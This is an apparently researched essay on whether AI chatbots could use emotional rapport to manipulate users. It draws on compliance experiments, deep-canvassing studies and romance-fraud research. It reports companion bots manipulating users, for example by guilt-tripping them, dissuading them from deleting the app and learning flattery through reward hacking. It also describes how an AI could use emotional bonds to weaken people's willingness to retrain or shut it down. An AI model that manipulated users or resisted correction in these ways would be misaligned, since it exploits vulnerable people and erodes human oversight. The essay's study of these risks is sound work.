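# Emotional rapport as a channel for AI manipulation of users

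## What rapport is and how it could carry manipulation

Rapport is the sense of connection that can form between two parties in a conversation when they pay attention to each other, the tone is warm and the exchange runs easily. Doctors, salespeople and confidence tricksters all cultivate it because people tend to go along with those they get on with. Chatbots built on large language models can now hold warm, attentive conversations with millions of people at once, so AI safety researchers ask whether a chatbot, or whoever controls it, could use rapport to influence people against their own interests.

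Rapport-based influence is the part of a change in belief or behaviour that would not have happened without the rapport. Suppose a user has talked to a chatbot every evening for a month. The user first wanted help with a job application, but by the second week was describing a divorce, and the chatbot, which remembers earlier conversations, had started asking how the day had gone. Now it suggests moving some savings into a particular investment service, and the user does so. This is rapport-based influence only if the user would not have moved the money after getting the same suggestion and arguments from an unfamiliar chatbot.

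*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial that varied how relationship-seeking a chatbot was, meaning how far it invited a social bond by, for example, claiming feelings, disclosing things about itself and expressing interest in the user. Users' sadness when conversations ended rose by about 1.9 percentage points a week across all versions, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones, even as the conversations became less enjoyable. This is evidence of a growing bond, but it doesn't show that users would act on a chatbot's advice about something like moving their savings.

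### Kinds of closeness and kinds of influence

In everyday speech, people group several different things together as closeness. These form at different speeds, and evidence about one may not apply to another. Liking is a favourable feeling towards someone. It can arise in minutes, over a joke or a compliment, without any real closeness.

Rapport is a property of an interaction, not of either party alone. *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990) divides it into mutual attention, positivity (friendliness and warmth) and coordination, the sense of being in step. An interaction can have one of these without much of another. Old friends in a heated argument, for example, may coordinate very well but show little warmth. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal proposed that new acquaintances judge rapport mostly by attention and warmth, and that coordination matters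 more later, when people expect fewer misunderstandings. They also noted that someone who feels no interest or warmth can display the signs of both, and that this may produce a real feeling of rapport in the other person. Coordination is harder to fake because it depends on being able to take the other's perspective. They were writing about gesture and expression between people, so applying their work to typed conversation is an extrapolation, though it seems a fair one. A chatbot can be attentive and friendly in its first reply, and one that remembers a month of conversations also has much of what it would need for coordination.

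Intimacy, the closeness people build by sharing personal matters and feeling understood, usually takes longer to develop than rapport. *Intimacy as an interpersonal process* (1998) used diaries that people filled in after each social interaction to test a model in which a person's own disclosures and their partner's responsiveness both contribute to intimacy.

Attachment is wanting to keep a relationship and feeling distress at losing it. Some theorists define it more strictly. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) requires evidence both that a person turns to the partner for safety when threatened and that, at other times, the person feels secure enough because of the partner to explore the world. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that both behaviors, along with seeking closeness and distress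 at separation, appear among users of AI companions, which are chatbots that their makers offer as friends or partners. The looser definition is enough for studying influence, because distress at losing a relationship already gives somebody leverage.

Compliance is doing what another party asks, whether or not one's beliefs change. A user who moves the savings to please the chatbot, while still doubting the investment, has complied. Persuasion is any influence that changes a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication, and manipulation is persuasion that works by getting round or weakening a person's reasoning. Some writers use "persuasion" only for giving reasons, as Simon (2026) does in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. The broader definition used here follows El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from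 Persuasive Generative AI*. They point out that real conversations mix giving reasons with manipulation, as when a fitness coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

### Five routes from closeness to compliance

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, describe six mechanisms by which generative AI persuades: trust and rapport, anthropomorphism (people reading human traits into the system), personalisation, deception, openly manipulative strategies such as threats, and alteration of the choice environment, for instance by setting a default. The model behaviours they list as building trust and rapport are politeness, apparent shared interests, mimicry, praise, sycophancy (agreeing with the user whatever the facts) and statements about the relationship, such as simulated empathy or professed emotional dependence. The support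 for these is uneven. Some of it comes from experiments with computers and robots that long predate language models, and they only hypothesise that a model could speed up rapport by feigning shared interests.

After building rapport with a user, an AI would still have to use it to get the user to act. It could do this in at least five ways, and romance fraudsters already use them.

The simplest way rapport could carry manipulation is by increasing contact. Someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot comes back, and each return gives the system another chance to make a request. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that people spent four times as long in conversations on Character.AI, a companion platform, as on ChatGPT. A user who declines a paid upgrade on Monday can be offered it again on Thursday, after a bad day at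 work. This can succeed even if closeness doesn't cloud the user's judgement. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that a long exchange also lets a system persuade in steps too small to notice.

Closeness also leads people to reveal what they fear and want, which can then be used to persuade them. If the divorcing user has mentioned dreading an old age without money, an investment pitch can open with that fear. However, Simon describes a British study with more than 42,000 participants in which tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics did little to persuade them, while adding more facts did a good deal. Demographics are very different from what a user confides over a month, though, so this route remains mostly untested.

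Trusting someone means being willing to depend on them despite the possible bad consequences, and people tend to check an adviser less when they depend on them. A user might look up a supplement recommended by an advert, but order one without checking if the chatbot that kept them company through months of insomnia suggests it. Kirk and colleagues cite research on human relationships in which emotional closeness impaired judgement and made people readier to take advice. It is less clear whether a chatbot earns such trust by behaving like a companion. In the US study reported in *CompanionSim* (2026), participants rated simulated chatbots that showed companionship behaviour as slightly less likable than others, and trusted them less. Claims about a relationship with the user consistently put people off. Perhaps, though this is speculation, people find such claims presumptuous from an unfamiliar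 chatbot but would welcome them from one they know.

As Kirk and colleagues suggest, users might also come to feel indebted to a system or want to please it, much as they would with a friend. A chatbot that comforted someone through a bad night and later asks for a five-star review is using that sense of obligation. One that says it is lonely also appeals to the user's care. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which deals with teenagers and companion chatbots, advises designers not to imply that the AI has needs the user must satisfy.

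A person may also comply to keep the relationship. In the first study of *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), nearly every emotionally bonded participant expressed strong distress at the prospect of losing the AI or its shared memories. The threat usually comes from the platform, where one update can erase months of history and the user can do nothing about it. A platform could exploit this fear by warning users that the chatbot will forget everything unless they buy a subscription. People also influence each other through the wish to keep a relationship. *Social influence* (2004), a review of research on compliance and conformity, lists preserving meaningful relationships as one of three goals that leave people open to influence, along with holding accurate beliefs and thinking well of themselves.

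### When influence through rapport is manipulation

Repeated asking and well-chosen arguments need not impair a person's reasoning. Influence through unchecked trust, guilt or fear of loss seems worse, but whether it counts as manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined, and philosophers disagree about that.

Robert Noggle's 1996 account holds that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals. A chatbot that makes a user feel guilty for logging off would qualify, since the guilt does not fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) raises a problem for such accounts that bears directly on rapport: charm offensives and emotional blackmail look manipulative but need not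 create any faulty belief or feeling. Noggle's 2025 version defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. This covers both trickery, which induces a faulty mental state, and pressure, which gets people to act against their better judgement.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that influence must be hidden to be manipulative. A manipulator steers someone's decision without that person knowing, typically by exploiting a weakness in how the person decides. The paper compares two cases to argue against Noggle. In the first, friends parade fine martinis before someone who ought not to drink. This creates a bad desire, but it isn't manipulation, because the friends act openly and the choice remains the drinker's. In the second, friends secretly plan to keep the person sober and post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person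 will see them. This is manipulation, even though it improves the decision.

A companion chatbot might easily say that it will be lonely if the user leaves, and the two accounts can disagree about whether this is manipulation. If the claim is false and the user believes it, it is manipulation on both accounts. If the user recognises a guilt trip and stays anyway, Susser and colleagues would say that the user was moved by a bad reason, not manipulated, while Noggle could still call it manipulation. A definition that covers both hidden steering and open pressure is more practical for studying chatbots, because someone reading a transcript can seldom tell what the user noticed.

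Influence through rapport is not wrong as such. Therapists, teachers and friends influence people this way all the time, mostly for the good. A therapist's warmth, for example, is part of why a frightened patient attempts a feared task. The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further and argues that manipulation itself is often benign, with romance as the leading example. But none of this explains how the therapist differs from the fraudster.

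One difference is whether the aim is hidden. The patient knows what the therapist is trying to do, and the plan would still work if the patient heard all of it. The user with the savings does not know whether the chatbot's maker earns a commission. Patricia Greenspan's view that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship helps explain why this matters, since people expect a salesperson to be on commission but don't expect it of a friend.

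Harm to a person's interests affects how bad the influence is, but it is a poor test of whether manipulation took place, because honest advice can also lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine an AI that uses sound arguments to persuade someone to eat better, and the person then develops an eating disorder. They call this an outcome harm and distinguish it from process harm, the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy regardless of the outcome. Conversely, a teacher might trick a student into taking a course that does the student good, and many people would still think the trick needed a justification.

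Bypassing a person's reasoning comes closest to what makes rapport manipulative. Rapport can get someone to listen to an argument they would otherwise have dismissed, so that the argument persuades them, or it can persuade them in place of an argument. One way to distinguish the two is to imagine telling the user who gains, what the chatbot was aiming at, and how the closeness served that aim. Most therapy patients would continue treatment after such a disclosure. But if a user would withdraw an investment on learning these things, they were not acting on their own judgement when they made it. This test misses open pressure, which can work even on people who recognise it.

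El-Sayed and colleagues argue that because AI systems have no emotions or bonds, their rapport-seeking behaviour always risks deceiving the user about what lies behind it. This is a confident claim about machine minds, and the argument needs only a weaker one, that training can produce warm words whether or not the system feels anything. Warmth also doesn't have to come with pressure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the absence of emotionally manipulative tactics in one app, Flourish, as a sign that such tactics are a design choice.

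### Who might be steering

A criminal operator has the simplest motive. The model needs no goals of its own, because the operator sets the aim and uses the model to hold patient, fluent conversations with more victims than any human team could handle.

Companies want engagement, sales or data. The same review of anthropomorphism describes a companion app whose bot, in some cases, sold services to users who had formed romantic attachments to it, or collected their personal data. The chief executive of Replika, another companion app, has described a product that is always there and never criticises, and asked, "how can you not fall in love with that?" But an AI may also become manipulative without the company planning it. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so it has more mess to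 clean. Kirk and colleagues describe a social version, in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions to get longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. A model trained on user approval can learn to flatter users even if nobody at the company decided that it should.

Kirk and colleagues propose a remedy they call socioaffective alignment, which means aligning a system while taking account of how it and its user influence each other. Work on aligning AI with human goals has usually treated those goals as fixed, with the system learning them and the person judging the results. In a long relationship, the system affects both the goals and the judging, so it could come to satisfy its user perfectly by changing what the user wants. Kirk and colleagues concede that it is still hard to tell a legitimate change of preference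 from undue influence.

The remaining possibility is that the model has aims of its own. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires intent, and philosophers dispute whether a model can have intent. On Michael Klenk's alternative account, a manipulator need only disregard whether its method reveals good reasons to the target. To judge the danger, it is enough to know whether the model reliably acts as if it had an aim.

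Rapport becomes a catastrophic risk when the model has its own aims. Fraud and aggressive selling can ruin people, but institutions can pursue the humans responsible. The last defence against a model with its own aims is people's willingness to restrict it, retrain it or switch it off. Safety researchers call a system corrigible if humans can modify it or shut it down without resistance. Kirk and colleagues observe that emotional tactics can create this resistance: Replika chatbots have dissuaded users from deleting the app, and people have grieved when companion services closed. If the engineers who decide whether to withdraw a model had the same feelings, or if those feelings led the public to campaign to keep it, human control would weaken without any hacking. This argument extrapolates from companion apps, and nobody has yet observed the effect at that scale.

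Rapport would matter there only if several conditions held at once. The model would need aims that persist across conversations and conflict with those of its overseers. Rapport would have to add to the effect of information and argument, including for acts that people have strong reasons to refuse, such as breaking a security rule. The influence would also have to go unnoticed, and either reach a few people with unusual access or push a great many in the same direction. Evaluators therefore separate propensity, which is how often a model shows manipulative or relationship-seeking behaviour, from efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or actions change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy.

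Simon doubts that AI persuasion will have large effects in general, because it is hard to get someone's attention and harder to change a view they already hold. A chatbot that someone talks to every evening already has their attention, but it would still have to change their view. How hard that is depends on how firmly they hold it, and an engineer's refusal to hand over a password is much firmer than most people's opinions about where to keep their savings.

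## Experiments on people: does liking raise compliance?

In the best-known experiments on liking and compliance, a stranger typically asked a student to buy a raffle ticket or comment on an essay, a much smaller request than asking for a password or the person's savings. Researchers cite these experiments in support of the psychologist Robert Cialdini's liking principle, which holds that people prefer to say yes to those they know and like.

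Cialdini arrived at the liking principle by observation, working among salespeople, fundraisers and marketers and noting which techniques they taught and used. Cialdini reasoned that techniques that fail die out, so those that survive in many trades probably work. Six principles seemed to lie behind them: liking, reciprocity (people return favours), consistency, social validation (people do what others do), authority and scarcity. *Lobbying, fast and slow*, which applies the list to lobbyists, recalls Cialdini's example of the Tupperware party, where people buy kitchenware at a friend's house. The guests may well buy for the friend's sake, but they have also accepted the friend's hospitality and watched other guests buy. Reciprocity and social validation could therefore explain some of the sales, and it takes an experiment to separate their effects from that of liking.

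### Liking or obligation?

Dennis Regan ran an experiment on liking and compliance in 1971. Each male student rated paintings alongside Regan's accomplice, who posed as another participant and had behaved either pleasantly or unpleasantly beforehand. During a break, the accomplice went out and, for some of the students, came back with two Cokes and gave them one. Other students got a Coke from the experimenter, or nothing. Afterwards the accomplice asked each student to buy raffle tickets for a new car, saying that whoever sold the most would win $50. Students who had received a Coke from the accomplice bought twice as many tickets as those who had received nothing, according to *4.7 Discuss the use of compliance techniques* (2017), a teaching page for psychology students.

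The Coke might have worked by making the students like the accomplice, or by making them feel they owed something. To find out which, Regan had them rate how much they liked the accomplice. Students who had received no favour bought more tickets the more they liked the accomplice, but liking made no difference among those who had accepted a Coke from the accomplice. Regan concluded that the favour worked by making students feel obliged rather than by making them like the accomplice.

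This matters for chatbots because they routinely do favours for users. A user who has had hours of free help with a job application might feel indebted to a chatbot without being especially fond of it. If Regan is right, making the chatbot colder would do little to reduce the influence that comes from feeling indebted.

Later experiments give mixed support to Regan's conclusion. In *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance* (Whatley, Webster and colleagues, 1999), 166 undergraduates received either a small favour or no favour before a request. The favour increased compliance even when they thought the person who had done it would never find out whether they complied, though it had more effect when they expected that person to know. This fits a sense of obligation that people feel even in private, plus some concern for appearances. But Goei, Lindsey and colleagues (2003), in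 *The Mediating Roles of Liking and Obligation*, got the opposite result to Regan with 73 female undergraduates. Favours increased both liking and feelings of obligation, but only liking affected compliance.

*The Effects of Liking and Obligation on Compliance* (Shaw, 2008) tried to vary the two separately. An accomplice did each student a favour by walking them to a room where an experiment had supposedly moved, and asked them to come back later and help shelve some books. Outside the room, the accomplice bumped into someone. Of the 60 students in the first experiment, 75% came back to help if the accomplice apologised to that person, 50% if they swore at them and 40% if they said nothing. The overall difference fell just short of statistical significance, and some of the students seemed to find the insult funny. In a second experiment, 70% helped both when the accomplice complained that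 showing people around had held up work all day and when the accomplice said the break was welcome.

Shaw then combined the two manipulations in an experiment with 44 students. None of the 11 who met a rude accomplice and heard the complaint came back, compared with six of the 11 who met a considerate accomplice and heard the same complaint. Shaw inferred that no amount of obligation will make people comply with someone they dislike, but a group of 11 is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The thesis also lists results for a different ordering of the messages, which don't show the same pattern. In that ordering, five of 11 people helped the rude accomplice after the complaint, and four of 11 helped the considerate one.

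Regan's experiment is a good reason not to attribute all of a friendly person's influence to liking, but it doesn't settle whether liking or obligation matters more. Obligation also seems to have limits. Shaw describes an experiment by Boster, Fediuk and Kotowski in which people were asked to keep quiet about someone cheating in an exam. Those who had received a favour felt no obligation to agree, perhaps because the favour now looked like a bribe.

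### Fleeting attraction

Jerry Burger and colleagues at Santa Clara University raised liking without doing anyone a favour, which avoids the problem with Regan's study. In one of their 2001 experiments, participants sat in silence across a table from a stranger for a few minutes. In another, they picked 20 adjectives to describe themselves and then saw a list that another participant had supposedly picked, with 17, ten or three of the same words. On the way out they met this person, who asked them to read an eight-page essay and write a page of comments.

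In 2004, Burger's group tested similarities that reveal nothing about someone's character. They led female students to believe that they shared a birthday with the person making the request, or told participants that they and the requester both had "type E" fingerprints. Some heard that this type was rare (2% of people) and others that it was common (80%).

The table gives the results and those of two similar experiments. In one, by Emswiller, Deaux and Willits, students dressed either as hippies or in conventional clothes asked other students for change for a phone call. In the other, Guéguen, Pichot and Le Dreff emailed students a survey about diet. Burger reviews most of this work in a chapter of *Six Degrees of Social Influence* (Kenrick, Goldstein and Braver, 2012).

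| What the two people shared | Request | Agreed | Agreed in comparison groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few minutes of sitting in silence | Comment on an essay | 55% | 20% (no earlier contact) |
| 17 of 20 adjectives | Comment on an essay | 77% | 60% (ten shared), 43% (three shared) |
| A birthday | Comment on an essay | 62% | 34% (different birthdays) |
| A rare fingerprint type | Comment on an essay | 82% | 55% (common type), 48% (told nothing) |
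| A style of dress | Lend a dime | 68% | 46% (different styles) |
| A surname | Complete a 15–20 minute survey | 96% | 52% (different surnames) |

All of these results point the same way, but the individual figures are less reliable than they look. Among people with no special link to the requester, the share who agreed to comment on the essay ranged from 20% to 60%, so the setting, and probably chance, made a large difference. The size of the effect also depends on which groups are compared. In *The Influence of Fleeting Attraction*, Jeremy Dean says compliance almost doubled in the adjective experiment, from 43% to 77%, but half of that gap comes from people being less willing than usual to help someone who seemed unlike them.

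The fingerprint result is the most useful for thinking about manipulation because a shared fingerprint type, unlike shared values, is no evidence that someone is trustworthy or likely to return a favour. People still responded to it, though only when they thought the type was rare. Burger explains this with the psychologist Fritz Heider's idea that people feel a bond with someone when they share something that sets them apart from those around them. In another of the 2004 experiments, participants gave more to a charity collector whose name badge matched their own first name, but not when the sick child in the collector's photograph had their name. The effect therefore seems to depend on similarity to the person asking.

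Trivial similarities can also get people to talk about themselves. In *The influence of incidental similarity on self-revelation* (Martin and Guéguen, 2013), interviewers stopped passers-by and asked them increasingly intimate questions about sex. People refused less often when the interviewer claimed to share their birthday. A chatbot could claim a shared home town just as easily.

According to Burger and Caldwell (2011), such findings arise because most people agree to requests from friends as a rule of thumb, and extend this to strangers who merely act like friends. Burger and Caldwell cite an experiment by Dolinski, Nawrat and Rudak in which people complied more after a short dialogue with the requester than after listening to a monologue. Chatbots hold dialogues by default, so if this result carries over to them, they would have a small advantage over an advert or a leaflet even before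 saying anything warm.

An early experiment suggests that liking matters more for larger requests. In *Behavioral effects of interpersonal attraction*, Baron (1971) led 60 female undergraduates to like or dislike someone by varying how far that person's attitudes matched theirs and how favourably the person had rated them. More of them complied when they liked the person, but only if the request was relatively large. If people follow the rule without thinking, the opposite should happen, because larger requests give them more reason to think. Perhaps almost anyone will grant a tiny request, so liking makes little difference. Because Baron compared liked people with disliked ones, some of the difference may come from people refusing those they disliked.

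### Closeness in 45 minutes

Liking someone because of a fingerprint is very different from feeling close to them. In 1997, Arthur Aron and colleagues published what is now the standard laboratory method for producing closeness. Two strangers spend 45 minutes taking turns answering the same 36 questions, which come in three sets and grow more personal. An early question is whom they would most like to have as a dinner guest. In the last, each shares a personal problem and gets the other's advice on it. Because both people answer, neither reveals much more than the other.

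Pairs who took turns answering increasingly personal questions reported feeling closer afterwards than pairs who spent the same time on small talk. Matching partners on their attitudes, or telling them to expect to like each other, made little difference, so the closeness seems to have come from the exchange itself. A chatbot could copy this format by asking a slightly more personal question each evening and sharing an invented secret in return.

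But Aron's group measured how close people felt and did not test whether one partner would then do what the other asked, so the procedure's success is not evidence that closeness raises compliance. They also thought it unlikely that the procedure produced loyalty, dependence or commitment, which take longer to develop and would matter most to someone who wanted to exploit the relationship. In the terms used here, the procedure creates some intimacy but probably not attachment.

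### Conversations that change minds

People can agree to read an essay without changing their opinions. Political scientists have tested whether a friendly conversation can change opinions, mostly by studying deep canvassing. In deep canvassing, campaigners go door to door, listen to voters without judging them and swap personal stories about the issue.

A celebrated study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported that canvassers could change attitudes, but LaCour had faked the data, as The Monkey Cage's *How do you soften attitudes about transgender people* (2016) recounts. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who helped expose the fraud, then ran their own experiment. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016), 56 canvassers spoke to 501 voters in South Florida, who were randomly assigned to a conversation about transgender people or one about an unrelated subject. A single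 conversation of about ten minutes about transgender people reduced prejudice, and the effect lasted at least three months. This is much stronger evidence of influence than agreement given face to face, because a voter answering a survey weeks later has little reason to please the canvasser.

AI researchers have since prompted chatbots to use the method, but its warm, attentive listening may not be the part that works. Kalla and Broockman (2020), in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes Through Interpersonal Conversation*, reported three more field experiments. In the first, on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants, canvassers who only made arguments had no effect. Those who also exchanged stories and listened without judgement shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. An effect of that size would leave about 53% of the people canvassed more accepting than the typical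 person who was not canvassed. The other two experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, found effects of about 0.08 and 0.04. The stories and listening together had a small effect, but the design could not separate one from the other.

Kalla and Broockman next compared kinds of storytelling that earlier experiments had combined. Their results, in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023), support "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone from the group in question. This suggests that the effect comes from the content of the conversation. A story about what an immigrant went through gives the listener information, even if it also stirs feelings.

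In *Listen for a change?*, Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of listening. Professional canvassers spoke by video with 1,485 people in the United States about unauthorised immigration, for about ten minutes each. The researchers independently randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser practised high-quality, non-judgemental listening. They measured the results straight after the conversation and again five weeks later.

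People thought better of canvassers who listened well and thought more about what they heard. The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and the change lasted, but the story was just as persuasive without good listening. Porat, one of the researchers, says in *Listening Builds Trust, But Stories Change Minds* that listening has clear value between people but may do less to change minds than many had assumed.

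Of the experiments described here, this is the best evidence against the idea that rapport makes people more persuadable. The experiment was large, the researchers registered their plans in advance, and they confirmed that the listening improved how people saw the canvasser. A user's high opinion of a chatbot is not a sign that the chatbot has influenced their beliefs. The experiment leaves some room for doubt, because ten minutes with a stranger is a weak form of rapport and many people had already made up their minds about immigration.

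The results also conflict less with Burger's than they might seem to. Commenting on an essay is a favour to the person who asks, so liking that person is a reason to do it, whereas changing one's mind about immigration does nothing for the canvasser. If this explanation is right, a chatbot's warmth would have more effect on whether users agree to requests such as "stay a little longer" or "subscribe so we can keep talking" than on whether they believe its claims about the world.

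### From small favours to costly ones

Because the researchers randomly assigned people to conditions, the compliance experiments are good evidence that brief contact or a trivial similarity can make people more willing to grant a stranger's request. However, the requests were small. Buying a raffle ticket costs little, reading an essay takes perhaps an hour, and a decent person might do either for anyone. Participants also had almost no relationship with the requester to lose by refusing.

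It is hard to say whether months of closeness would influence major decisions more than a few minutes influence minor ones. A request for someone's savings gives them time and reason to think, and relatives or a bank may step in. The finding that people did not feel obliged to protect a cheat also suggests that they become wary when a request looks wrong. But a companion of several months can draw on detailed knowledge of the person's worries and on their fear of losing the relationship, which a stranger in a laboratory can't. Burger and colleagues found in 1997 that the influence of a single favour fades with time, but a companion can do a new one every day.

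No ethics committee would let researchers befriend people for months and then ask for their savings. Romance fraudsters do this routinely, but there is no control group in these cases, so we can't use them to measure how much the relationship raises compliance.

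## Romance fraud: interviews, scripts and losses

Romance fraudsters pretend to love someone, usually a person they met online, and then take that person's money. In the older form, the fraudster asks for help with something like an invented hospital bill. In romance-baiting, the fraudster persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. Many people call this "pig butchering", a name that some researchers avoid because it demeans the victims.

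Most research on romance fraud relies on what victims remember. *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?*, by Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues, reviewed the studies published from 2000 to 2021, only eight of which dealt with offenders. Researchers most often used the framework from *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (Whitty, 2013). Whitty interviewed 20 people, usually for three to five hours each. Sixteen had lost between £300 and £240,000, and the other four had believed in the relationship but lost no money.

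### Building the relationship

Whitty divides the fraud into seven stages, and the first two come before the victim feels close to the fraudster. The victim hopes to find an ideal partner, and the fraudster supplies a profile that seems to fit, such as a widowed army officer with a child or a young nurse. All 20 interviewees found the photograph attractive. At this point the victim only likes the person in the profile, but that is enough to get a reply.

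Whitty calls the third stage grooming. People who meet through dating sites usually try to see each other within weeks, but the fraudster claims to live or work abroad, so the couple can only write and talk. One woman got an email every morning and chatted with the fraudster for two hours every night. She felt addicted, and said you come to "live for that email". Victims also confided things they had never told previous partners.

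The constant contact gives the fraudster many chances to ask for something, and what the victim confides helps the fraudster decide what to request. A woman whom Whitty calls Fiona told the fraudster how much money she had and that she wanted to live in France. He said he would like to marry her and match her money so they could move there together. After about a month he announced an emergency, and she sent more than £90,000 over a weekend.

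Whitty explains this speed with the communication scholar Joseph Walther's idea of a hyperpersonal relationship, one that becomes more intimate online than it would in person. A writer can show only their best side, and the reader fills the gaps with an idealised picture. Victims reread the messages, which strengthened the effect. The same could apply to a chatbot, which also communicates mostly in text and never has to meet the user in person.

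Fraudsters prepare their victims long before they ask for money. Carter, in *The Language of Romance Crimes*, points out that the victim has to cooperate willingly, so the fraudster must avoid causing alarm and makes early requests seem a normal part of a romance. In *Distort, Extort, Deceive and Exploit*, Carter (2021) analysed how one fraudster made demands as part of a story about ill health and urged secrecy for the sake of the relationship and the victim's own happiness. Carter likens these tactics to coercive control, a pattern of domination found in domestic abuse. Secrecy keeps away the friends and relatives who might recognise the fraud, which closeness alone does not do.

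### Asking for money

Towards the end of the grooming stage, the fraudster may test the victim by asking for a gift. Victims who send one then get requests for money. Other fraudsters skip the gift and invent a crisis, such as a car accident on the way to the airport. A crisis appeals to the victim's care for the supposed partner and leaves little time to check the story. Most victims thought they would get the money back.

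The sense of obligation that Regan created by giving people a bottle of Coke seems to have played only a small part in these frauds. Whitty found only a couple of cases in which the fraudster sent a gift before asking for money. In one, a woman received flowers, chocolates and a teddy bear, and then began to pay. The delivery also convinced a sceptical friend that the man was genuine, so the gifts may have worked by making him more believable rather than by making her feel indebted.

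Some fraudsters threatened to end the relationship. One woman sent money after a break-up and reconciliation. Threats could also backfire. One man who had begun to ask questions left when the fraudster turned aggressive and accused him of not caring.

Many of Whitty's interviewees asked for proof, and the fraudsters sent boarding passes and fake letterheads. One woman wondered why an American general would fly with a Nigerian airline, then accepted a story about a Nigerian ambassador. Whitty thinks that victims worked hard to explain away whatever conflicted with the relationship they wanted to believe in. If so, closeness may make people accept poor answers more than it stops them from asking questions.

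Once victims start paying, they also keep going because they have already spent a lot and the promised meeting always seems close. In a few cases, when the money ran out, the fraudster persuaded the victim to undress on a webcam and sometimes used the recording for blackmail. Carter traces a similar path in real messages, from romance to requests for money and intimate images, and then to open threats. By that point the fraudster is relying on fear, but got the images through the earlier closeness.

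### Inside the scam compounds

Organised crime groups run romance-baiting on an industrial scale, mostly from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level work, most of them because traffickers forced them to. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

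Gressel and colleagues divide the fraud into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook stage, workers message large numbers of people and find out about their jobs, families and experience of investing. In the Line stage, which lasts weeks or months, a worker chats with the target every day, posing as a caring and successful friend or lover, and gradually brings up investing. In the Sinker stage, the target puts money into a fake trading platform that displays invented profits. The fraudsters often allow a small withdrawal to make the platform look real, then press for larger deposits. If the target tries to take out the rest, the fraudsters invent fees or technical problems.

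One of the five victims refused to invest for a long time. Instead of pressing, the fraudster praised this caution and asked for help managing his own account, while describing the life they would have together. This turned the investment into a favour to a partner, the kind of request that people in the experiments seemed more likely to grant when they liked the person asking.

In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and Line stages. The remaining 13% handled the Sinker stage, along with strategy, money laundering and technical systems. The figure may not hold for other compounds, but it suggests that the people running this one thought long conversations were worth paying for. Besides building closeness, the conversations identify who has money and make the false story more believable.

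When a target seems to trust the persona, the worker hands the account to senior staff. Gressel and colleagues write that all 145 insiders described this handover, but they give the number as 127 in their list of interview themes. The victim believes the same person is still writing, so the trust carries over to the senior staff. A chatbot could therefore contribute to a fraud without ever mentioning money, just by being good company until a human took over.

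From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, adjust the tone of messages and draft replies from the chat history. A minority described early experiments with automation, such as one worker using a model to talk to several targets at once. Nobody reported a model running the whole Line stage, let alone the whole fraud. Insiders said the main obstacle to automation was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model.

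Gressel and colleagues expect falling prices to remove that obstacle. AI's abilities may not be much of an obstacle either, since volunteers in their week-long trial trusted an AI partner more than a human one. But insiders considered the final stage too important to leave to a machine, so the researchers expect humans to keep doing it. The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and other contacts, so these accounts may not represent the whole industry.

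### Who pays and who does not

*The online dating romance scam* (Buchanan and Whitty, 2013) gives a partial measure of how often romance fraud fails, which interviews with victims can't provide. It draws on a survey of people on a large European dating site. Of the 826 users who gave complete answers, 130 said a fraudster had deceived them, but only 20 of those had lost money. The other 110 had believed in the false partner, at least for a while, and paid nothing.

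These proportions are rough, because only 853 of the more than 250,000 people invited completed the survey. The researchers also didn't measure how close each person had felt to the fraudster. Some of the 110 who lost nothing may have recognized the fraud within days, before anyone asked them for money.

Buchanan and Whitty surveyed users of a dating site and of a support site for victims to test whether loneliness, personality, thrill-seeking or romantic beliefs distinguished victims from other people. In both samples, only romantic beliefs predicted who had been fooled. The strongest predictor was idealisation, the belief that one's partner and relationship will be close to perfect. The researchers judged the effect too small to be of much use in prevention. They may have slightly understated it, since victims on the dating site scored nearly half a standard deviation higher on idealisation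 than other users. But many people with high scores had never fallen for a fraudster.

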